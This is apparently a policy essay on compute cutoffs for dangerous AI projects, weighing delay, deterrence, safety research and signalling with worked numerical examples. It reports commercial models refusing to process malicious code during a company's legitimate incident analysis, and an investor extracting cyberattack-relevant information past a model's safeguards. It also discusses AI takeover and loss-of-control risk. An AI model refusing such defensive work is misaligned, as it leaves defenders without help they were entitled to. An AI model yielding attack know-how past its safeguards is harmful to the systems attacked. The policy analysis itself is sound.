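Anthropic's limited release kept Mythos from many defenders as well as from attackers. A hospital or volunteer maintainer outside the programme could not use the model to search their own systems for vulnerabilities. In June the US government banned access to Mythos worldwide, then lifted the ban at the end of the month.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem for a developer deciding whether to publish the weights of a finished model. If the developer withholds them, others may seek a substitute by building their own model, stealing one, copying one by distillation or waiting for a foreign release. Sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at rate λ_S and ordinary defenders at rate λ_D. Withholding gives adversaries an access advantage over defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. In Commey's illustrative case, adversaries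 take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43, a difference of about four and a half months.

Commey does not conclude that developers should publish. Publication also helps opportunistic attackers, who would not have looked for a substitute, and nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. The paper compares four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy is best in some of them. Permanent control is best in 18%, but that share falls to 8% with narrower ranges for the assumptions and rises to 32% with wider ones. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often control would be best in practice.

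One of the four policies gives selected defenders the model first and publishes it later, much as Anthropic planned for Mythos. If the model is never published, the chance that defenders finish before adversaries find a substitute is μ/(μ + λ_S), the same formula as before. If defenders need two years on average to finish and adversaries need three months to find a substitute, the defenders succeed 11% of the time with a one-year window and barely more often with an unlimited one.

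Measurements of hacking ability suggest that substitutes for closed models now arrive quickly. Commey cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026 that leading models with published weights matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025. An intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, also in July 2026, showed how controls can hinder defenders. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models refused to process the malicious code. The staff completed the analysis by running the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

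A compute cutoff acts earlier, on a model that does not exist yet, and it leaves defenders with the AI tools they already have. The worry that restrictions deprive defenders of tools therefore mostly does not apply. It does apply if a government restricts compute so broadly that defenders run short too, or if the developer would have shared its model with them. The Glasswing partners used Mythos to search for flaws, but defenders cannot do that with an unfinished model. If the developer under the cutoff is behind its competitors, defenders can use another company's equivalent model. If it is the leader, no equivalent exists, and their work will probably go more slowly.

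Commey's point about substitutes does carry over, because a cutoff delays attackers only if they have no other way to get the capability. Suppose attackers in the running example could also get it from a second source, such as a rival's published weights, which also takes 12 months on average. The chance that the 18-month defences are ready before attackers get the capability is then 25% without the cutoff and 33% with it. The second source halves the cutoff's benefit, even though the cutoff still delays the original project by six months.

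### Resilience also takes time

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that governments should rely on restricting access at all. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that this approach is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defences. Resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, depends on many separate measures, most of which would still work after such a breakthrough.

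Their main evidence comes from computer security. Programs that search automatically for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted these tools and benefited more than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. Governments did not have to restrict the tools. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful. In the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they accept that short restrictions can give defenders time to prepare. They say that if restrictions can gain a few months at most, investment in resilience is urgent.

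That is a good argument against relying on cutoffs alone, but a weaker one against using them at all, because a delay and faster defensive work add to each other. Kapoor and Narayanan's political objection is more troubling. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and American governments have been poor at providing all of these. The executive branch can restrict a few companies on its own, which makes restriction tempting. If officials then treat the problem as solved and put off the defensive work, the delay achieves nothing.

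One weakness of resilience is that it takes time to build. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) suggest that a few weeks' warning may have been all that defenders needed against Mythos. Their examples are Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, which could patch their own products. The open-source backlog suggests that a few weeks was far too short for everyone else. Leicht and Phillips-Robins are still right that software is the easier case. Vaccines, stocks of protective equipment and systems for detecting outbreaks have long lead times, and a government that starts on them after a dangerous model appears cannot expect to finish within months.

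The type of defence matters as much as the type of threat. Rules requiring suppliers to screen DNA orders could probably take effect sooner than a new kind of vaccine could be developed, so a six-month delay might be enough to get them in place. The same delay would help a vaccine programme finish before the threat arrives only if the programme had started years earlier. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore want governments to begin screening, disease surveillance and stockpiling before the next dangerous capability appears.

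Funding the wrong part of the work would also waste the months gained. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security. The credits can help maintainers write and test patches, but if projects spend them mainly on finding more flaws, the queue for human reviewers will get longer.

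## Using the months for safety research and stronger action

The defences described so far address misuse and would do much less against loss of control. To reduce that risk, researchers can use the months gained from a cutoff to work on alignment, the problem of building systems that reliably do what people want. Governments can use the time to take stronger action against the dangerous project, such as court orders, inspections or negotiations with the country that hosts it.

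### A longer lead for careful developers

Suppose that in the running example a more careful developer would finish a comparable model in month 10, two months before the reckless one. Without the cutoff, if the careful developer spends more than two extra months checking its model, the reckless developer finishes first. The cutoff delays the reckless developer's model to month 18, so the careful developer's lead grows from two months to eight. It can spend six more months on safety and still finish two months ahead.

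This chain can break in several places. A developer's lead is measured against its nearest rival, which may not be the one the cutoff delays. If a third developer would finish in month 13, the cutoff lengthens the lead by only one month, from two to three. There will usually be such a rival, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

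The careful developer may also choose not to slow down. It has its own investors and customers, and it can use a longer lead to get further ahead.

Even if the research gets done, the reckless developer still finishes its own model in month 18. The research makes that model less dangerous only if the developer adopts the results or someone else uses them to contain the model. A developer that ignored warnings before the cutoff may ignore free safety methods too, though adopting a finished method takes much less work than inventing one.

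### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes the fullest recent argument for making this kind of time in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that safe development depends on progress in safety, the ability to judge risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to steer or slow AI development when safety requires it. Safety work takes time at every stage. If each generation of AI arrives before people have learned to control it, they will eventually lose control. Having AI do the safety research shortens the work, but it still takes time. Carlsmith complains that some opponents of restraint admit that survival might require a slowdown but still rule one out, which amounts to planning to die in those scenarios.

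A leading developer can slow down alone, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. This needs nobody else's agreement, but it can last only as long as the lead. Longer restraint needs several developers or countries to slow down together, and Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about that, especially between rivals such as the United States and China. He still concludes that "limited or temporary success" can make a significant positive difference, partly because researchers do the easiest useful work first, so the first years of a slowdown would be the most valuable.

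Another reason is that delay does less harm than one might think. Safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could save many lives, and delay postpones that benefit. Carlsmith puts the background risk of death at about 0.75% a year for an individual, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year for civilisation. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. This calculation is for an idealised slowdown that binds everyone. A cutoff aimed at one developer holds back fewer of AI's benefits, since other companies keep delivering them, but it also gives less protection.

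Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could prevent anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years by controlling compute. That may be too optimistic, because the essay uses an older estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, they would catch up in one year and two years respectively. Carlsmith does expect progress to slow if restraint also leaves researchers with less compute for experiments.

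Carlsmith worries, among other harms, that democratic countries might lose their lead to authoritarian ones, which could then use AI to gain lasting military and economic dominance. How much a cutoff adds to this danger depends on its target. Suppose the leading American developer is three months ahead of the next American company and seven months ahead of the best Chinese one. Cutting off the leader for six months would shorten the American lead over China from seven months to four, because the second American company would move to the front. Cutting off every American developer for six months would shorten it to one month.

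Supporters of slowing down think the United States could halt for a while without losing its lead. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. That is longer than the four to eight months by which the group estimates China now trails, because Chinese developers would have fewer American models and methods to copy. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the more important American advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute, which a slowdown would leave in place. That advantage depends on the export controls holding.

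### Whether anyone uses the time

Delay does not produce safety research by itself. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The baseline is a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research, most of it early on, cuts the chance to 51% without changing when any new capability arrives. Of the rules compared, the best one that also slows capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

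Gan's percentages follow from assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk, so they are no guide to the real risk. The model also limits how long a regulator may hold back any capability, and a longer delay might help more. But the model illustrates how extra safety work can reduce risk without any delay, while a delay alone does little to prevent loss of control.

Anthropic's delay suggests that a developer can redirect its people within weeks. The company postponed the main training run of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Parekh adds that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work,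 on top of dozens who had already moved. The fixes should make the company's models harder to steal, but they are not evidence of progress on alignment.

Anthropic chose its delay and had a plan for it. A compute cutoff instead leaves the reckless developer's staff with spare time, while the careful developers stay as busy as before. They gain a longer lead but no new researchers, so safety work will continue at its usual pace unless a company or a government decides to put more people and compute into it.

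Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, and wants AI systems to do much of the work. That requires plenty of compute and access to capable models. A cutoff aimed at one project leaves both available to everyone else, but a restriction on the whole industry would need an exemption for safety research. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, so it proposes requiring companies to spend at least a set share of their compute, perhaps 25%, on research whose code and results they publish. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay for research that its competitors could also use.

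### Why late months may be worth more

The same August proposal argues that time is worth more late in AI development than early. The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with the period between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Near the end of that period, moving too fast is more dangerous because the systems are more powerful. Researchers can also accomplish more in a month by using those systems for safety research and advice on governing AI. A rule that permanently limits capability research to a fixed share of compute adds most of its extra time near the beginning of the period, when a month does less good.

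The group therefore preferred a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government requires the company to keep it below a limit. In its example, the period lasts a year and a half at full speed and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Under the proposed regime, the chance falls to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain and gives these numbers "for the sake of example". Delay accounts for only part of the drop. Unlike a compute cutoff, the regime would also push companies to use safer designs, monitor their systems more closely and withdraw any model they caught misbehaving.

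Carlsmith's view that the first years of a slowdown are the most valuable is compatible with this, because it is about how the benefit declines over time, while the AI Futures Project is describing when a slowdown should happen. If both are right, a short delay late in the process is worth more per month than a long one that starts early.

By November, members of the group had turned against the regime they had preferred, partly because of its timing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares the regime to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may work less well than expected. Westover also doubts that anyone knows how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of compute that goes to improving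 capabilities. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of AI development by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent a takeover, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable arrangement.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei (2026) makes a much milder proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but wants development to go slowly enough for people to manage the risks. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, which build better ones in turn. Under the proposed law, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait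 substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

According to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), Amodei expects the wait to act as a "control rod" that keeps the loop from running out of control. An essay from September expresses the wider hope that slower progress will give risk prevention time to keep up, and that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds that "we must make wise use of the time we gain".

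The proposed wait would probably provide less than a year. Gould and Bostock tested it with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports similar results from the project's own modelling.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
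|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The results agree partly because they come from the same group's modelling, and Lifland stresses that they are medians of wide distributions. The total delay can exceed one wait because the wait recurs with each new model. The total is still short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) gets 84 days for the 14-day version by assuming six more generations of models and no progress during each wait, and finds even that hopelessly inadequate. The AI Futures Project had suggested a wait of about nine months.

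Lifland estimates that postponing Anthropic's training run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. The delay is so short because research done in the meantime lets the company train a better model when it starts. A cutoff that only postpones a frontier developer's next big run may therefore achieve very little if the developer keeps enough compute for its experiments.

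### When to impose a cutoff

Even if late months are worth the most, a cutoff doesn't have to wait until a project is nearly finished, because the months it adds come later than the cutoff itself. In the running example, the cutoff comes in month 6, but the extra time falls between months 12 and 18. Other developers keep working in the meantime, so safety researchers have better AI tools to use by then. If the reckless developer is the leader, those tools may not have improved as much, and the extra months will be less productive.

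An early cutoff can also add more months if the developer can't replace its chips. As before, the cutoff in the table below halves the developer's speed until it finds replacements.

| Time needed to find replacement chips | Delay from a cutoff in month 6 | Delay from a cutoff in month 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 2 months |

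The early cutoff delays the project three times as long as the late one when replacements take a year, but has no advantage when they take two months. An early cutoff also gives the developer more time to sign contracts with other suppliers or buy its own machines, so the authorities may have nothing left to cut off by the critical stage of the work.

Waiting lets the authorities learn more about the project. In month 6 they might halt a harmless model on little evidence, while by month 10 tests of partly trained versions may have revealed the danger. But they don't know when training will finish. The developer in the example could finish in month 8 with luck, so a cutoff planned for month 10 might come after the developer has copied the finished weights elsewhere.

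The authorities can reduce this dilemma by preparing before any emergency, even if they act late. They can write the contract terms, settle who has the power to order a cutoff and agree on the warning signs. Carlsmith favours "building the brakes" now so they are available if the evidence worsens. The AI Futures Project recommends trying moderate restrictions immediately, because officials and companies need practice, and because a government that plans to wait for a clear danger signal may change its mind or recognise the signal too late.

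### Whether slowing down makes later progress more sudden

Critics of slowing down often point to overhang, the gap between the AI that developers have built and the AI they could build with the chips and methods already available. If developers stop training large models while chip factories and researchers keep working, the gap widens, and when the restriction ends, someone can close it with a single model. At the sixfold yearly rate used earlier, which combines more chips with better methods, a developer's effective compute grows by a factor of about two and a half in six months. A developer that trains nothing for that long could put the whole increase into its next model, without releasing anything in between.

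Carlsmith lists this among the ways restraint could do harm, because a civilisation that had not adapted to the built-up progress would face it all at once. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also considers it a blunder to halt AI and resume later from a worse position, and prefers to adjust the speed of progress. The AI Futures Project accepts that long international agreements have this problem. It describes unused compute as "dry tinder" that could fuel a very fast acceleration if an agreement collapsed. As a safeguard, it has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction".

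The objection is much weaker when only one developer is cut off. The provider will normally rent the chips to somebody else, so no idle stock builds up. Other companies keep releasing models that people can learn from. The developer's own methods may also improve more slowly while it lacks compute for experiments.

If the developer only partly catches up, some of the delay remains. Even a jump back to its original schedule would leave the world with no less time than it would have had without the cutoff. But progress would be less gradual, which matters most when the cutoff hits the leader, because nobody else has an equivalent model that could show what is coming. Returning the compute in stages, with tests at each stage, would make a jump less likely. Amodei's waiting period mostly avoids the problem, because a company could release a new model to the public before using it for capability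 research.

### Time for governments to act

A government that wants to stop a project for good must find out what the developer is doing, identify a legal power, obtain an order and enforce it wherever the project now runs. Suppose officials in the running example begin this work when the cutoff takes effect in month 6, and need nine months. They finish in month 15, which is in time only because of the delay. If they first spend four months deciding whether to begin, they finish in month 19, which is too late even with the delay.

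Governments often lack the legal power to take stronger action. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order American companies to slow down with little preparation, though some of its proposals might need approval from Congress. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported in September that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but might not do so quickly. Congress is unlikely to pass a new law during a six-month delay unless the bill is nearly finished beforehand. Inspections need preparation too, and the AI Futures Project wants governments to choose auditors and agree on their access in advance. If the developer has moved abroad, a domestic court order may not reach it, and the government must then rely on sanctions or negotiation.

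Carlsmith gives a reason negotiation could work even between rivals. In an invented example, your country runs a 50% risk of human extinction if it alone rushes to build superintelligence, and the risk is 60% if the rival gets there first. If neither rushes, the risk is 10%. Each country then has reason to do what it expects the other to do, whether that is rushing or going slowly. A delay gives each country time to establish whether the other will rush. It won't help if one government dismisses the risk, since that government will rush whatever the other does.

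There is some historical evidence that delay can lead governments to give up dangerous projects. *Frustration and Delay* (2019), by the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch, argues that controls on the supply of nuclear technology matter even when they don't block a weapons programme outright, because the setbacks and lost years give a government more occasions to reconsider. Brazil's military ran a secret nuclear programme from the late 1970s, and a newly elected civilian president, Fernando Collor, publicly ended it in 1990. Pakistan, by contrast, lost a promised French reprocessing plant in 1978 but continued its uranium enrichment programme with parts it bought covertly, and tested weapons twenty years later.

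It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to supply controls, because governments that gave up nuclear programmes often faced diplomatic pressure or received security guarantees as well, and some had new leaders with different aims. Koch's argument supports combining delay with pressure and guarantees more than relying on delay alone.

The comparison with AI is also loose. A delayed AI project gets easier while its sponsors reconsider, unlike a bomb programme. AI developers can also earn money from intermediate models, which gives them a reason to continue that a secret weapons programme lacks. Nuclear programmes often lasted for decades, long enough for governments to fall and alliances to change. A company's board can change its mind faster than a government can, but it has far fewer chances to do so during a six-month search for chips.

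## Deterring less committed actors and signalling to others

A cutoff that would only delay a determined actor can still deter others from starting. A developer that thinks a provider or a government may cut off its compute must take the likely loss into account, and some projects will no longer be worth starting.

### When the threat is enough

Let V be the gain a developer expects from a project after paying its ordinary costs, C the loss that a cutoff would cause it, and p the chance it sees of suffering one. It gives up when

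pC > V

or, put another way, when p is greater than V/C. The loss C includes dearer replacement chips, extra wages and the income lost by finishing late.

Suppose a start-up expects to spend $300 million on a project and earn $320 million from it, so V is $20 million. If a cutoff would cost it $100 million (C), it will give up the project once it thinks the chance of a cutoff is above 20%. Even a certain cutoff would not deter a determined actor, whose V is larger than C. For example, a rich company that expects to gain $5 billion from a similar project would go ahead even if it were sure to lose the $100 million.

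The same start-up will behave differently once it is under way. Suppose it has already spent $200 million when the cutoff comes. Finishing will cost the remaining $100 million plus another $100 million because of the cutoff, and the project will then earn $320 million. The start-up would never have begun if it had expected the cutoff, but carrying on now leaves it $120 million better off than stopping, so the cutoff only delays the project.

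Real developers do not calculate this precisely. A start-up that could not survive a $100 million loss would give up at a probability below 20%, while a founder who believes the model will save the world may ignore the calculation.

Deterrence is easy to miss because it works before any cutoff happens. For example, 21 developers might be considering dangerous projects, and the threat of a cutoff might persuade 15 of them to give up. If the authorities cut off the other six and all six find other chips, someone who counts only the cutoffs will find six failures in six attempts, even though the policy prevented 15 of the 21 projects.

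### Evidence from economic sanctions

Political scientists ran into this problem when measuring whether economic sanctions work. The standard collection of cases gave a success rate of 34% for 1900 to 1990, and a stricter reading of the same cases gave 5%. Drezner (2003) argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that these figures leave out most of the successes. A government that believes the threat and would rather concede than suffer sanctions will concede before they begin, so the sanctions that are imposed fall mainly on governments that would rather endure them. Only five of the 116 cases in the standard collection had ended at the threat stage, before sanctions were imposed.

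Drezner tested the argument on 195 cases in which the United States threatened or imposed economic penalties over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental protection. Officials usually have to announce such threats formally, so researchers can find the ones they never carried out. A case counts as a success only if the other government changed its conduct.

| Dispute | Success when the US only threatened | Success when the US imposed sanctions |
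|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Environmental protection | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

More than two thirds of the disputes ended without sanctions, and these had a higher success rate in all three areas than the disputes that ended with them. The difference in the trade cases could be due to chance, but the overall difference is very unlikely to be. The comparison cannot show what governments would have done without a threat, and Drezner calls the findings "hardly conclusive". Disputes over fishing nets and tariffs may also be a poor guide to projects that a government or company considers vital.

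Threats often worked even though the United States did not always carry them out. In 45 of the 135 threat-only cases, the other government conceded little of substance and the United States still did not act. Many of the governments that suffered environmental sanctions gave way within days, once they saw that the threat was real. A short compute cutoff might similarly convince a marginal actor that had not believed the threat.

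Even a full list of threats omits governments that were deterred before they received one. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for such governments in the history of nuclear weapons. The study combines statistics on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 with a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. Miller finds that since then the threat has deterred countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes, but sanctions have not halted established ones. The threat deterred countries that relied on the United States for trade and protection, because they had the most to lose. The regimes that went ahead were isolated enough that sanctions could do them little harm, and those sanctions mostly failed.

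Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the researcher. Other changes, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, may explain part of that fall. Miller's better evidence is that countries that depended more on the United States were more likely to abstain. That could also be because countries under American protection had less need for a bomb, but South Korea and Taiwan faced serious threats and still gave up their programmes. In an ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book, reviewers largely accepted the claim about sanctions.

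If AI developers respond in the same way, the threat of a cutoff will work best on those that rent all their chips from a few American companies. Developers with their own chips or a government behind them will carry on, so most of the cases in which the authorities have to act will involve them. To test whether the threat works, researchers could copy Miller's method and compare how many risky projects the two groups start before and after the government announces its policy. An absence of cutoffs would be weak evidence that the threat works, because it could also mean that nobody was planning anything dangerous or that the authorities are not finding the projects.

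The size of the threatened loss matters as well as its likelihood. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a paper on American foreign aid and sanctions, cites research showing that threats are far more effective when the threatened consequences are severe. A developer loses little if one provider refuses its business but others will take it, so a joint threat from several large providers should deter many more projects.

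Deterrence also weakens over time. If the compute needed for the start-up's project falls to a third in a year, its costs may drop from $300 million to about $100 million and the loss from a cutoff to about $33 million. If the finished model is still worth $320 million, V rises to $220 million and no threat of a cutoff will be enough to deter the start-up. In a commercial project, competition will probably have reduced the model's value by then. But a criminal or a hostile government may find the ability just as useful a year later, so lower compute costs can turn such an actor from marginal to determined.

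### Many small risks and one large one

Suppose one determined actor has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and twenty marginal actors have a 1% chance each. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.9 × 0.99²⁰

or about 26%. Deterring fifteen of the twenty reduces the exponent to 5 and the risk to about 14%, even if the determined actor carries on exactly as before. Stopping the determined actor and leaving the other twenty alone would reduce the risk only to 18%.

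One objection is that the most dangerous actors are the hardest to deter. The table shows how much this matters for different numbers. The last column gives the risk if the authorities stopped the determined actor but deterred nobody else.

| Chance of disaster from each actor | Risk if all go ahead | Risk if the threat deters fifteen | Risk if only the determined actor stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined 10%, marginal 1% | 26.4% | 14.4% | 18.2% |
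| Determined 30%, marginal 1% | 42.7% | 33.4% | 18.2% |
| Determined 50%, marginal 1% | 59.1% | 52.5% | 18.2% |
| Determined 10%, marginal 0.1% | 11.8% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Determined 10%, fifteen deterrable actors 0.2%, five others 3.4% | 26.5% | 24.3% | 18.4% |

Deterring the marginal actors reduces the total risk by less when the determined actor is more dangerous. If each of the fifteen marginal actors has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, stopping the determined actor becomes better than deterring the fifteen once its chance of causing one passes about 14%. Even if that chance is 50%, deterring the fifteen still lowers the total risk by nearly seven percentage points.

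The objection is much stronger in the last row. The twenty smaller actors have the same average risk as in the first row, but most of that risk comes from the five that ignore the threat. Deterring the other fifteen lowers the total by only about two points, compared with twelve in the first row. The benefit of deterrence therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from developers that would give up in response to the threat.

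Nobody has measured that share for AI, and it could be large or small. A developer that ignores warnings is likely to ignore threats too, which would concentrate the danger among those that carry on. But a poor start-up may be more careless than a rich laboratory that can afford a large safety team. Some disasters also depend on a flaw that many models share, so developers' chances of causing them are not independent. Deterring fifteen developers would help less in those cases, because one of the remaining six could trigger the same disaster.

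The number of marginal actors depends on the policy's aim. If it targets frontier training, there may not be twenty companies to deter, because very few can afford to train a model at the frontier. If it instead targets a fixed capability, more developers can afford to pursue it as it gets cheaper. Eventually the necessary compute becomes so cheap and common that losing a supplier hardly matters. The threat of a cutoff is probably most useful before then, when many developers can afford the project but would still struggle to replace their chips.

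### Harmless projects

Officials and providers will sometimes cut off the wrong developer, and their record will look worse the more dangerous developers the threat of a cutoff deters. Suppose providers host 1,000 large projects in a year, 21 of them dangerous, and officials correctly identify 90% of the dangerous projects but wrongly condemn 2% of the others. They would cut off about 19 dangerous projects and 20 harmless ones. If the threat first deterred 15 of the dangerous developers, they would cut off only about five dangerous projects and the same 20 harmless ones.

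Wrongful cutoffs also deter developers that never suffer one. A harmless start-up with the same finances as the dangerous one above has a 2% chance of losing $100 million. Its expected loss of $2 million is well below its expected gain of $20 million, so it goes ahead. If officials wrongly cut off a quarter of harmless projects, the expected loss would be $25 million and the start-up would give up. Developers would also have less reason to choose a safe design, because it would protect them less from a cutoff. The threat of a cutoff makes projects safer only if dangerous projects are much more likely than harmless ones to lose their compute.

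Crude rules may deter harmless users more than determined ones. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* reports that in December 2026 the cloud provider Bitdeer began blocking internet addresses in all the countries on an American export-control list and tightened identity checks on every customer. Bitdeer gave no date for reviewing the restrictions. Blocking by address stops a university researcher in a listed country, but not a customer who disguises its location.

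The harm from deterring a harmless project includes the loss of what its users would have gained, such as a better medical tool or a cheaper competitor to an existing model. This loss is as hard to measure as the benefits of deterrence, because developers may never say that they gave up a project for fear of a cutoff.

### The general cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the strongest general argument that delaying AI costs lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. In the simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If it arrives safely and cures ageing, they have 1,400. Launching it with a chance x of killing everyone still raises life expectancy if

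(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

That calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. When waiting makes AI safer and the initial risk is high, Bostrom usually finds some delay worthwhile, typically less than ten years. Many of the more detailed scenarios favour reaching the necessary capability quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full use while researchers study the real system.

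Under Bostrom's assumptions, the six-month delay in the running example is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe outcome from 80% to a little over 81%. People in his model have a 1-in-40 chance of dying in each year before superintelligence, so about 1.25% of them would die during the delay. With Carlsmith's lower death rate, an increase to 80.3% would be enough. Both improvements are small, but the delay might not achieve either if nobody uses the extra time.

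Delay does less harm when it affects only a single project that officials have rightly judged dangerous, because other developers keep working. Delaying a dangerous project also gives up less, because people get the long lives in Bostrom's calculation only if the launch goes well. Suppose a reckless developer's system has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and a careful developer could launch a similar system six months later with a 10% chance. On Bostrom's figures, life expectancy is 700 years with the reckless launch and over 1,240 years with the later one.

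Most projects that a cutoff might affect will not produce superintelligence, so their benefits and dangers are usually smaller. Bostrom's argument applies more strongly to wrongful cutoffs. If a broad threat frightens off many careful developers, the field may slow without becoming much safer.

### What a cutoff tells other people

A cutoff changes what people believe about the next one. The developer that loses its compute learns that the authorities are serious and, if they explain their decision, what it must change to get the compute back. Other developers revise their estimates of p and C. Other providers learn whether they would be alone in turning away a customer, and so may lose the business to a competitor. Foreign governments learn how much the country is willing to sacrifice to prevent dangerous AI, and whether they can safely depend on its technology.

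People have good reason to believe an act that requires sacrifice more than a statement. A government that does not care about dangerous AI can issue a warning as easily as one that does, but it is much less likely to shut down a project that brings in tax revenue and prestige. Suppose observers see a 30% chance that a government is serious. If both kinds of government would issue the warning, hearing it leaves the estimate at 30%. If a serious government would order a cutoff that sacrifices those benefits with 80% probability and an unserious one with 10%, seeing the order raises the estimate to about 77%.

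A cutoff is evidence that a government is serious only if an unserious government would have wanted to avoid the sacrifice. If an unserious government had a 60% chance of punishing the same company anyway because of a grudge, seeing the order raises the estimated probability that the government is serious only to 36%. Likewise, when the United States cuts off a Chinese developer, it gives China no evidence of restraint, since a country racing to win would do the same. The United States would make a real sacrifice by cutting off a leading American developer. That could matter in Carlsmith's example of two rivals, in which each has reason to go slowly if it believes the other will.

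A compute provider can send a costly signal too. If SpaceX ended its agreement with Anthropic, for example, it would lose that income until it found another customer. Elon Musk's promise to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI did harm has cost SpaceX nothing so far.

### The order of June 2026

The nearest real case is a US government order to Anthropic in June 2026, though it concerned access to finished models rather than compute. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking ability and safeguards against misuse. A more powerful related model, Mythos 5, was available only to selected organisations. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, found a way to get information from Fable 5 that could help with cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive telephoned senior officials, according to *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier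 models* (Wheatley, 2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, claims that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, and that the company declined.

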